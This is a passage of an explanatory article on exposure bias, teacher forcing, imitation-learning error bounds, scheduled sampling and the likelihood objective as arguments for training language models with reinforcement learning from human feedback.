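# Exposure bias and the limits of supervised fine-tuning as reasons for reinforcement learning from human feedback

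## How language models learn from demonstrations and how they generate text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and uses those probabilities to write. Developers usually turn one into an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues the training on demonstrations, which are responses that a person or a stronger model has written to sample prompts. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes its own responses and training pushes it towards the ones people would prefer.

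Imitating good demonstrations seems like it should be enough to train a model, and some researchers think it is. Those who favor further training after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually give two reasons. First, SFT teaches a model to continue text that somebody else wrote, but in use the model continues its own text. Second, SFT grades the model on one small piece of text at a time, while people judge the whole response. It is hard to tell how serious these problems are without knowing how models are trained and how they generate text.

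### Tokens and prefixes

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. At each step the model takes in a prefix, which is the prompt plus the response tokens so far, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. One of these tokens marks the end of the response, so the response's length depends on the same predictions as its wording.

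Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact. Any distribution over whole responses can be factored this way, so predicting one token at a time does not, in principle, limit which distributions a model can represent. Any weakness in SFT must therefore come from how training sets the individual factors or from what their product measures.

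### Learning from a demonstration

SFT adjusts the parameters to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. A product of hundreds of numbers below one is tiny, so the calculation uses logarithms, and the product becomes a sum. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts and demonstrations, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

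where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over the dataset. The usual name for this loss is next-token cross-entropy. Pretraining minimises the same thing over all its text. In SFT, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, developers normally mask the prompt, so that only the tokens of the response count.

In this example, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the demonstration is "The capital is Canberra." Each word counts as one token, and so does the full stop. The probabilities below are invented, but a half-trained model might well produce similar ones.

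| Response so far | Next token in the demonstration | Its probability | Loss (minus the natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| The | capital | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| The capital | is | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| The capital is | Canberra | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| The capital is Canberra | . | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| The capital is Canberra. | end marker | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives the whole demonstration a probability of about 0.13. Adding the last column gives 2.05, which is the negative logarithm of that probability and the loss on this example.

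About half of that loss comes from the fourth row. If the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.55 there, a training step will shift some of that probability to "Canberra", as it should. In the fifth row, the response so far reads "The capital is Canberra", even though this model would more likely have written "Sydney". Training always supplies the true prefix, however bad the last prediction was. This is called teacher forcing, a term that Ronald Williams and David Zipser introduced in 1989 for an earlier kind of neural network. It works like an exam in which every question builds on the one before, and the examiner marks each answer and then gives the student the correct one before the next question.

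Training this way has two advantages. An early mistake does not interfere with learning from later tokens, and because the developer has every prefix before training starts, a modern network can compute all six predictions at once. However, this demonstration gives the model no practice at continuing from "The capital is Sydney".

That gap has an exact form. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical, and its value depends on the order in which one takes them. Minimising cross-entropy, Aboulalaâ shows, is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of the data, $\hat{P}$, to that of the model, and this divergence splits into one term per position. Leaving the prompt out of the notation:

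$$D(\hat{P} \,\|\, P_\theta) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}} \Big[ D\big(\hat{P}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

The term in brackets is the model's error in predicting the next token after a given prefix. The average outside the brackets weights each prefix by how often it occurs in the data, so a prefix that never occurs there has zero weight.

A model can still handle prefixes that have zero weight in training, because it uses the same parameters for all prefixes. As Aboulalaâ points out, contexts with similar continuations end up with similar internal representations, so what the model learns about one carries over to others that were not in its training data. The weighting would not matter if the model matched the distribution behind the demonstrations exactly, since it would then produce prefixes with the same frequencies as the people who wrote the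 data. In practice the match is never exact, and in general no setting of the parameters reproduces the process that wrote the text, which is called misspecification. How much the gap between training prefixes and generated prefixes matters therefore depends on how good the fit is and how well the model handles unfamiliar prefixes.

### Generating a response

In use there is no demonstration. The model outputs its probabilities for the next token, a decoding method selects one, the program appends that token to the prefix, and the cycle repeats until the end marker comes up. Three decoding methods matter here:

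- Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step.
- Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, often after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them.
- Beam search carries several of the highest-scoring partial responses forward in parallel and returns the best complete one.

In the example above, greedy decoding correctly produces "The capital is" but then selects "Sydney". "Sydney" becomes part of the input, like the words of the prompt, and every later prediction depends on it. The model may stop there, describe the parliament buildings in Sydney, or correct itself, but SFT on this demonstration has not trained it to do any of these.

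The example also shows that some errors come from decoding. Suppose that after "Sydney" the model assigns the full stop a probability of only 0.40, still more than any other token, and then assigns the end marker 0.95 as before. The complete response "The capital is Sydney." then has a probability of about 0.09, against 0.13 for "The capital is Canberra." Greedy decoding misses the more probable response because "Canberra" is a less probable token than "Sydney" at the point where the two responses diverge. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) discuss this failure under its usual name, search error, in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. A beam search that kept both cities as candidates would have found the "Canberra" response, but the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of partial responses it keeps. Conversational systems have largely abandoned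 beam search, according to Aboulalaâ. Sampling at an unchanged temperature would produce "Sydney" at that point 55% of the time and "Canberra" 35% of the time. A bad response is therefore weak evidence about the training method unless the decoding method is known.

### Two objectives for one policy

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for all this. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state. For a language model the state is the prefix and the action is the next token, so the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is simply the distribution $P_\theta$ under another name. The environment is about as simple as an environment can be: it appends the chosen token and hands back the longer prefix. In these terms SFT is a case of behaviour cloning, which means imitating an expert by supervised learning on the expert's recorded actions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised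 Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, draw that connection and write the two training objectives next to each other. SFT maximises the log-likelihood of the demonstrations:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of the model's own responses:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ r(x,y) \big]$$

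Here $r(x,y)$ is a sequence-level reward, a single score for a complete response.

The formulas differ in two places. Under the expectation sign, $y$ comes from the dataset in SFT and from the model in reinforcement learning. The prefixes of $y$ come from the same source, so reinforcement learning trains the model on the prefixes it actually produces, including "The capital is Sydney". Inside the brackets, SFT scores how well the model matches a particular text, token by token, while the reward scores the whole response.

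Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. "It's Canberra." then gets a reward of 1. The SFT objective gives it no credit, and any probability the model assigns to it is taken away from the demonstration. An answer that names the wrong city contains only one bad prediction out of six under the SFT loss, but it is wrong for the person who asked, so its reward is 0. The reward need not be a smooth function of the parameters, because a technique called the policy gradient can train the model using scores alone.

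The first argument for going beyond SFT concerns who wrote the prefix, and the second concerns what gets scored. A developer can change either without the other. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reviews methods in which a smaller "student" model writes its own text and a stronger "teacher" model gives feedback on it. When the feedback is given on each token, the student trains on its own prefixes without a sequence-level reward. Conversely, a developer can collect a fixed set of responses, score each as a whole, and give the best ones the most weight in training, without the model writing anything during training. Moving from SFT to reinforcement learning changes both at once, so an improvement does not by itself show which change caused it.

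### RLHF in three steps

For a question like the one about Australia, a program can compute the reward. For most of what people ask of an assistant, no such program exists, and RLHF fills the gap with human judgement. The recipe that most later work starts from is that of Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

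1. The contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked alternative responses from the models, and the team trained a reward model to predict which response people prefer. This took about 33,000 prompts.
3. The team trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model. The 31,000 prompts for this step came with no human labels, since the reward model supplied the scores.

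In the third step, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. Jiang and colleagues write this divergence with the trained model first and the starting model second, whereas in SFT the data come first. Developers can also repeat the second and third steps, using new comparisons of the newest model's responses. Newer recipes increasingly blend supervised and reinforcement training, as Jiang and colleagues document, but developers still usually run one after the other.

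SFT is the first step of this recipe, so the dispute is mostly about whether to stop there. Hardly anyone proposes reinforcement learning on an untrained model. Ranzato and colleagues tried that on text in 2015 and could not get it to converge in a reasonable time, because with a vocabulary of around ten thousand words, a random policy almost never produces a sentence worth rewarding. It worked when they started from a model already trained with cross-entropy.

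### Where the phrase "exposure bias" comes from

The same 2015 paper introduced the phrase "exposure bias". Ranzato and colleagues, then at Facebook AI Research, used it to describe training in which a model is "only exposed to the training data distribution, instead of its own ...". They also identified a second problem, which is that the loss is computed word by word while evaluation covers the whole output. Both arguments for going beyond SFT were therefore published about seven years before InstructGPT.

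The setting was very different from that of a modern assistant. The team trained small recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, to write news headlines of about ten words, translate subtitles of talks from German into English (17.5 words a sentence on average), and caption images. The reward measured how much the output overlapped with a reference text.

Researchers now routinely apply the term "exposure bias" to the fine-tuning of large models. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) attributes the problem to resetting the prefix after each wrong prediction. Song and Zheng extend the term to students that learn from a fixed set of texts written by a teacher model. Some developers skip SFT on the task itself and go straight to reinforcement learning. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on systems that answer questions in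 many languages from English documents, gives exposure bias as a key reason for doing so. In its example, a response drifts into the wrong language early on, and the model then continues a kind of text that its demonstrations never contained.

A diagnosis made on ten-word headlines may not apply to today's models. Their longer responses give them more chances to reach prefixes unlike those in their training data, but they are also far better at each single prediction. The term "exposure bias" also often covers two separate claims. The first is that the model trains on prefixes from the data but generates from its own, which is true by construction of any model trained only with teacher forcing. The second is that early errors make later ones more likely, so the error rate climbs along the response. Ranzato and colleagues went directly from the first claim to the second, writing that errors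 "will quickly accumulate", and the 2026 papers mostly do the same. The second claim needs its own support, and imitation learning theory provides some by bounding how fast errors can grow.

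## The case that training on fixed demonstrations makes errors accumulate

Researchers encountered this problem with cars before text. In work published in 1989, Dean Pomerleau drove a test vehicle, recorded pairs of camera images and steering angles, and trained a small neural network to predict the angles from the images. This was an early case of imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, explains what goes wrong in a simpler version, where a person steers a kart round a video-game track and a program learns to predict the steering from the screen.

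The program predicts the person's steering well but drives off the road three or four times a lap. Bagnell's explanation is that the errors cascade. The person drove down the middle of the road, so nearly all the training images show the view from there. When the program steers slightly wrong, the kart drifts, and the screen shows a view that was rare in training. The program is more likely to be wrong there, which takes the kart further out. The usual explanations do not fit, because a linear rule is flexible enough for this track, the errors on held-out images are close to those on the training images, and a much larger set of demonstrations does not help.

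Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009) described the same failure in language processing in *Search-based Structured Prediction*. One of their examples is a model that labels the words of a sentence with parts of speech from left to right, using each label as an input to the next decision. They warned that a model trained with correct earlier labels can perform "nearly arbitrarily badly" when it has to rely on its own.

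### How a small error rate grows with length

Take a task of $T$ decisions in which each wrong decision costs 1 and the expert makes none. Train a learner on the expert's recorded decisions, and let $\epsilon$ be its average error rate in the states that the expert visits. For text, that is the chance of a wrong token after a prefix from the demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the learner's extra cost that grows with the square of the task's length. The bound is $T^2\epsilon$, and one way to reach it is as follows:

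1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in states that the expert would also have reached, so its error rate from training applies. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $s$ is at most $\epsilon_s$, the error rate at that step.
2. After the first mistake, the learner may be in states that the demonstrations never covered. A low training error puts no limit on its error rate there, so the worst case is that every later step is wrong too.
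3. A first mistake at step $s$ therefore costs at most $T - s + 1$ wrong steps, which is that step and everything after it.

Adding up over all the places where the first mistake can fall gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wrong steps}] \;\le\; \sum_{s=1}^{T} \epsilon_s\,(T-s+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{s=1}^{T}\epsilon_s \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the learner has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and the other because a single mistake can lead to errors in up to $T$ steps.

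Suppose the task has 100 steps and the learner errs once in a thousand steps on the expert's path, with the risk spread evenly. If it never recovers from a mistake, step $t$ is wrong with probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$, and the sum over 100 steps is about 4.9 expected wrong steps. If it recovers at once, the expected number is $T\epsilon$, or 0.1. The gap widens quickly as the task gets longer:

| Steps | Expected wrong steps if the learner never recovers | Expected wrong steps if it recovers at once |
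|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

For 100 steps the bound is 10, about twice the 4.9 in the table, because it covers the case where mistakes fall in the worst possible place. A learner with a 10% chance of getting the first step wrong, and no chance of a first mistake later, also has an average error rate of 0.001. If it never recovers, it makes 10 wrong steps on average. So nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions about the task or the learner.

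Daumé and colleagues cite a theorem of Matti Kääriäinen that gives a similar result for sequences of two-valued labels. A simple case that gives his formula is a string in which every label repeats the one before. If a model miscopies one label in a thousand, each label after the first miscopy is wrong until a second miscopy flips it back. The expected number of errors is about 4.7 over 100 labels, and over a very long string half the labels are wrong.

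Recovery here requires both that the learner stay accurate after its own mistakes and that the task let a competent actor repair them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $u$ for the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They prove that the learner's extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now its error rate in the states it reaches by itself. If the task doesn't allow mistakes to be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost can again grow quadratically with $T$, however the learner was trained.

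Whether a model can recover from an error in text depends on how the text is used. A model that writes "The capital is Sydney" in a chat response can correct itself in the next sentence, wasting only a few tokens. But a program that reads only the first city named will mark the response wrong even if the model corrects it.

The quadratic bound is an upper limit that some problems reach. The argument doesn't show that writing text is one of them, and later theorists have removed the quadratic term under certain conditions. But it does show that a low loss on demonstrations doesn't guarantee good long responses. Teacher forcing never tests what a model does after its first mistake, and depending on what they do then, two models with the same training loss can differ by a factor of about fifty over 100 steps.

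### Training on the learner's own mistakes

A learner trained on fixed demonstrations never sees the consequences of its own decisions, so Daumé and colleagues designed an algorithm that trains the learner on those consequences. The algorithm, SEARN (short for "search" and "learn"), starts with a policy that reads the right labels off the training data. In each round, it runs the current policy over the training inputs. At every state, it tries each possible next decision, lets the current policy finish the output, and records how bad the result is. A classifier then learns to pick the decisions that lead to the best outputs. The next round's policy uses this classifier with some small probability and the old policy otherwise, so the learner's decisions gradually replace the correct labels. At the end, SEARN discards the label-reading policy, which would be no use on new inputs.

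The expected loss of the result grows roughly as $T \ln T$ times the classifiers' average loss, which is far better than $T^2$. The guarantee requires $2T^3 \ln T$ rounds, or about nine million for a sequence of 100 steps. Daumé and colleagues considered this number very pessimistic, and in practice they used held-out data to decide when to stop.

For short tasks, Ross and Bagnell proposed a cleaner method that trains a separate policy for each step. The policy for step 5 learns from the expert's decisions in the states that the first four policies actually lead to, so it sees the same kind of state in training and in use. This stops errors from compounding, but it is impractical for long tasks because a thousand-step drive would require training a thousand policies.

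DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the practical version, and it is the method that later work on language models usually cites. Ross and colleagues describe a loop:

1. Record the expert at work and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states. The policy stays in control, so these answers only go into the dataset.
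4. Add the new pairs of states and actions to all the earlier ones, and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep whichever policy does best in validation.

A developer can also let the expert make some of the decisions in early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with irrelevant states.

After 15 rounds with about a thousand new data points each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the kart track. Plain supervised training did not improve as the team added more of the expert's laps. In a second experiment, on *Super Mario Bros.*, the supervised player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the demonstrations contained no examples of getting away from a wall. DAgger's player also got stuck in early rounds, but it then received the expert's advice for that situation and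 learned to get out.

The third experiment is the closest to text, and its effect is much smaller. The task was to read handwritten words letter by letter, using the previous predicted letter as a hint. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The words averaged about eight letters, and most of the information came from the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes could not affect. A language model depends far more on what it has already written, so in that respect the kart is the better comparison. But the kart's controller was a linear rule applied to a small image, and a large model trained on much of the web has a better chance of handling an unfamiliar state.

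DAgger's guarantee also depends on the lowest error rate that a single policy can reach across all the states collected, including the strange ones. Bagnell says that either the loop finds a policy that makes about $T\epsilon$ mistakes, or the growing dataset becomes too hard for the learner to fit.

### Why DAgger is hard to copy for text

Step 3 of the loop needs an expert who can name the right action in any state the learner reaches. This is easy for a kart, because a person can see which way to turn the wheel wherever the kart is, and can give the action as a single number.

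Suppose a model has written "The capital is Sydney", and somebody has to supply the correct next token. It could be a comma, leading to "no, Canberra", or a full stop, with the correction in a new sentence. If a program will score the answer by its overlap with a reference text, the best next token depends on every possible way of finishing. Ranzato and colleagues considered using DAgger for text generation and concluded that computing the best next word after an arbitrary prefix is generally intractable. Paying people to choose it is not much more practical. To label every prefix of a 300-token response, a contractor would have to think of a good continuation 300 times, rather than write a single demonstration of that length. Most of those prefixes would contain text that no sensible person would have begun, and the contractor would have to repeat the work when the next version of the model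 made different mistakes.

One reason to use reinforcement learning is that a reward requires somebody to judge the finished response, which is much easier than saying what should have come next at every point. Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning in 2015 in a method called MIXER. Others first tried to keep the next-token target without relying on an expert.

### Scheduled sampling

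*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed a small change to teacher forcing. Before each prediction, the training program feeds the model the true previous token with probability $p$, and otherwise feeds it the token the model has just predicted. The target is always the next token of the demonstration, so no expert is needed.

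The probability $p$ starts close to 1, because an untrained model's own tokens are noise, and falls as training goes on. The team suggested three schedules for training step $i$: a linear decay to a minimum, an exponential decay $p_i = k^i$ with $k$ below 1, and an "inverse sigmoid", $p_i = k/(k + e^{i/k})$, which stays near 1 at first, then drops and flattens near 0. They used the inverse sigmoid for image captioning, training a recurrent network on 75,000 images and testing it on 5,000 others. The scores below are BLEU-4, which measures how much a caption's sequences of up to four words overlap with those in captions that people wrote.

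| Where the previous word comes from in training | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Always the true caption (teacher forcing) | 28.8 |
| Coin flip between the true caption and the model's prediction | 30.6 |
| Coin flip between the true caption and a random word | 29.2 |
| Always the model's prediction | 11.2 |

The team's system built on this method won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. In the row with random words, which serves as a control, 0.4 points of the 1.8-point gain appear even though the wrong words have nothing to do with the model's own mistakes, so some of the benefit may just come from training with noise. The remaining 1.4 points suggest that practice on the model's own words helps further. On METEOR, another overlap measure, the coin flip raised the score only from 24.2 to 24.3. The method also improved the parsing of sentences into grammatical trees, but Bengio and colleagues could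 not tell whether it had fixed the mismatch between training and use or reduced overfitting on a small dataset.

In the last row of the table, the model was always fed its own predictions during training. This matches the conditions of use exactly, yet it gave by far the worst captions. Bengio and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning the task that way. Another flaw is that the target words stay the same whatever the model has written. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the demonstration is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the demonstration is "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk".

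Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this is more than an occasional nuisance. He analysed sequences of just two symbols, $x_1$ and $x_2$. With $P$ for the distribution of the data and $Q$ for the model, the quantity that scheduled sampling minimises, given unlimited data, is

$$D(P_{x_1}\|Q_{x_1}) + p\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_{x_1}}\big[D(P_{x_2|z}\|Q_{x_2|z})\big] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_{x_1}}\big[D(P_{x_2}\|Q_{x_2|z})\big]$$

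The first two terms are ordinary maximum likelihood. The third covers the cases where the model's own first symbol replaces the true one. The target for the second symbol then comes from a real sequence that may have started differently, so on average the model learns to match $P_{x_2}$, the overall frequency of second symbols, whatever came first.

Suppose the training data consist of "New York" and "Los Angeles" in equal numbers. Under maximum likelihood, a flexible model learns that "York" always follows "New". Now suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the model is given the true first word or its own prediction during training. In half of the training cases that begin with "New", the first word is the true one and the target is "York". In the other half, the model produced "New" itself, and the target is equally likely to be "York" or "Angeles". The model's best prediction after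 "New" is therefore 75% "York" and 25% "Angeles". It will write "New Angeles" a quarter of the time that it begins with "New", even with more data. If the model's prediction always replaces the true word, the split is 50–50, because the first word no longer carries any information about the second.

Statisticians call a training method inconsistent when it fails to recover the true distribution even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Scheduled sampling is inconsistent for every $p$ below 1. Huszár thought it pushes a model to memorise which words are common at each position and ignore the prefix, which would make the model robust to its own errors but not in a useful way. That fits the score of 11.2 for always using the model's predictions. He guessed that scheduled sampling could still win the captioning prize because training had stopped long before it reached the bad optimum.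 He agreed that models tend to go wrong after an unlikely prefix, but attributed this to using likelihood as the objective.

So training on the model's own prefixes is a full remedy only if the targets also make sense for those prefixes. A fixed demonstration cannot provide such targets once the model's output has diverged from it.

### LeCun's exponential argument

The best-known version of the worry about accumulating errors comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. His slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, call autoregressive language models, the kind that write one token after another, "doomed". If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the response outside the set of correct answers, then the probability that a response of $n$ tokens is correct is

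$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, works out the half-lives. At an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a fully correct response halves about every 70 tokens, and at 0.1% about every 700.

Miranda also notes that the formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers. None of these assumptions appear on the Harvard slide. LeCun (2025) added "assuming independence of errors" in his slides for a talk at New York University. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun had already called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

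Independence turns out to be less important than it looks. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ puts a correct answer out of reach, given that one was still within reach before it. The chain rule then gives, with no further assumptions,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)$$

The exponential decay follows if $e_t$ stays above some fixed level for the whole response, which it need not do. In the example about Australia, the model could hardly go wrong on "The", "capital" or "is", and nearly all the risk lay in the choice of city. If a long response contains ten decisions like that and a thousand tokens of routine wording, the relevant $n$ is closer to ten. A wrong step that the model later corrects should also not count towards $e_t$, because the correct answer is still within reach. Miranda proposes to test this by comparing the formula with a model that has two states, on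 track and off track, and some chance of returning to the track at each step. With the earlier figures of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, a one-in-ten chance of returning at each step cuts the expected number of wrong steps from 4.9 to about 0.9.

At $e = 0.1\%$, a response of 10,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. Yet in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) grants that AI systems can write code, prove theorems and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, tasks that take long chains of correct steps. Either the rate of fatal errors per token is now far below 0.1%, or the systems repair most of their errors along the way. The text of the Brown slides no longer includes the formula, although LeCun still advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models.

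LeCun's argument also does little to support the case for RLHF, though people often mention the two together. It applies to any model that writes one token after another, including one trained by reinforcement learning, and better training can at most lower $e$. LeCun himself recommends abandoning reinforcement learning in most cases, in favour of systems that plan by predicting the results of their actions. Ross and Bagnell's narrower argument supports the case better, because it ties the accumulation of errors to training on states reached by the demonstrator.

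### When teacher forcing teaches the wrong predictor

All of the arguments so far depend on the model predicting well after a correct prefix. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan questioned this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). They argued that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning the right predictor, and they designed a small path-finding task to show it.

The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms, each an unbranched chain of nodes, run outwards from a central start node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then names the start and a goal, which is the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path from start to goal. A person would trace the path backwards from the goal, which involves no choices, and then write it in reverse.

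Under teacher forcing, the model learns a shortcut. When it predicts the third node, its input already contains the true second node, and only one connection leads onwards from there, so looking up that connection gives the right answer. The same shortcut works for every later node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a "Clever Hans" cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. The shortcut fails only at the first step out of the centre, because all the arms start there. To choose the right arm, the model must work out the whole path, but it has already learned to predict the rest of the path without doing so, and only a single token still provides a training signal for the hard part.

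The models they trained learned the trick and then picked an arm at random, so with five arms they found the goal about one time in five. A model that takes the wrong arm follows it to the end. This is a small example of the worst case of the quadratic bound. Suppose there are five arms of five nodes each. The first choice is wrong 80% of the time, and all later predictions are correct when the prefix is correct, so the average error rate on demonstrations is 16%. In use, the model gets an average of four nodes out of five wrong, which is exactly $T^2\epsilon$. These errors come from a first choice that the model never learned to make correctly, rather than from drift into unfamiliar states.

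Bachmann and Nagarajan supported this explanation with two changes to the training. When they reversed the target, so that the model wrote the path from the goal back to the start, it learned the task. In some settings, it also learned the task when they hid the true path from the input during training and made the model predict all the nodes. Hiding the path removes the cue that the trick depends on.

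Later work has narrowed the conclusion. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), Arvid Frydenlund showed that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in other settings, such as when the training data include the same graph with several different goals. He concluded that part of the difficulty lies in how the task represents the graph. In a 2025 follow-up, he confirmed that the shortcut absorbs the training signal, but found several ways to get standard models to solve the task. He attributed much of the difficulty to the task being so minimal that it offers no intermediate steps to learn from. Real demonstrations usually have many such steps. The star graph proves that a model can reach a low average loss by relying on cues it will not have in use, but not how often this happens when people fine-tune large models on ordinary responses.

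### How papers of 2026 put the argument

Recent papers on fine-tuning mostly repeat the imitation-learning argument for large models. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* makes it most forcefully, calling teacher forcing a "comfort zone" in which the model never learns to recover from a mistake. Demonstrations contain only expert work, which implicitly teaches the model that everything in its prefix is correct. When a deployed model makes a mistake partway through a chain of reasoning, it treats the mistake as correct and builds on it. The paper cites the imitation-learning bounds to support its claim that the damage grows faster than the length of the response, and it rejects the idea that larger models and more data will solve the problem.

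The part about recovery is the strongest, since clean demonstrations do not show how to recover from a mistake. It is weaker as an argument for reinforcement learning in particular, because a demonstration can include a mistake and its correction, and SFT will then train the model to correct itself. The paper's own proposals also rely on supervised training. They keep the supervised loss but change the weight of individual tokens, giving more weight to those that correct a response after an error.

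*GRAFT* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to tool planning, where a model reads a request and writes out a sequence of software tools to run, each using the output of the one before. One wrong tool early on leaves the model planning from a state that the correct plans never reach. The paper's remedy closely resembles DAgger. After a round of SFT, the model writes its own plan. A frozen copy of the same model acts as the teacher, and it also sees a breakdown of the request into subtasks and the correct sequence of tools, which the student does not. The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities for the next tool at every step of the student's plan, right or wrong, while the SFT loss is kept to stabilize training.

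GRAFT produced exactly correct plans more often than methods based on retrieval or prompting. It also gives each tool its own token and trains the model on which tools can follow which, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of training the model on its own plans. GRAFT can work without an expert because every training request comes with a correct plan that the developer can show to the teacher, but most requests to an assistant do not come with a correct answer.

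## The case that likelihood is the wrong objective for whole responses

Even if a developer completely solved the problem of accumulating errors, a model trained with SFT could still fall well short of what users want. The model would handle its own prefixes as well as those from the demonstrations, and its responses would follow the same distribution as the demonstrations. It would therefore be careless or wrong as often as the demonstrators were, despite fully meeting the SFT objective.

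The second argument for going beyond SFT does not depend on the first, because it applies even to a single-token response, where errors cannot accumulate.

### Three causes of the mismatch

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, list three reasons why maximising the likelihood of human text differs from producing good text:

- Likelihood does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as using a different synonym.
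- Training pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones.
- When the model samples its own text, the prefixes shift away from those in training, which can make its output worse.

The shift in prefixes is exposure bias again. The other two causes would remain without it.

The earlier example about Australia shows that likelihood doesn't measure how serious an error is. After "The capital is", the half-trained model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.35, for a loss of 1.05. That loss depends only on the probability of the word in the demonstration, so it is the same wherever the other 0.65 goes. The response will probably still be correct if most of the 0.65 goes to "called", since "Canberra" is likely to come next, but it will be wrong if the model continues with "Sydney" instead.

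Likelihood's equal treatment of wording and facts also affects what a model learns first. A model that gives each of two words a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, whether the words are "big" and "large" or "1914" and "1941". Learning which adjective a writer prefers therefore reduces the loss as much as learning the right date. A model that could fit everything perfectly would learn both, but real models cannot, and most responses contain many more choices of wording than decisive facts.

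*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) points out that likelihood training never shows the model an incorrect translation of a sentence, so the objective doesn't rank a nearly correct translation above a very bad one.

### The two orders of KL divergence

SFT puts probability on poor demonstrations because of the order in which its loss compares two distributions. Let $P$ be the distribution of the demonstrations for some prompt and $\pi$ the model's distribution over responses. Maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model, which for whole responses is

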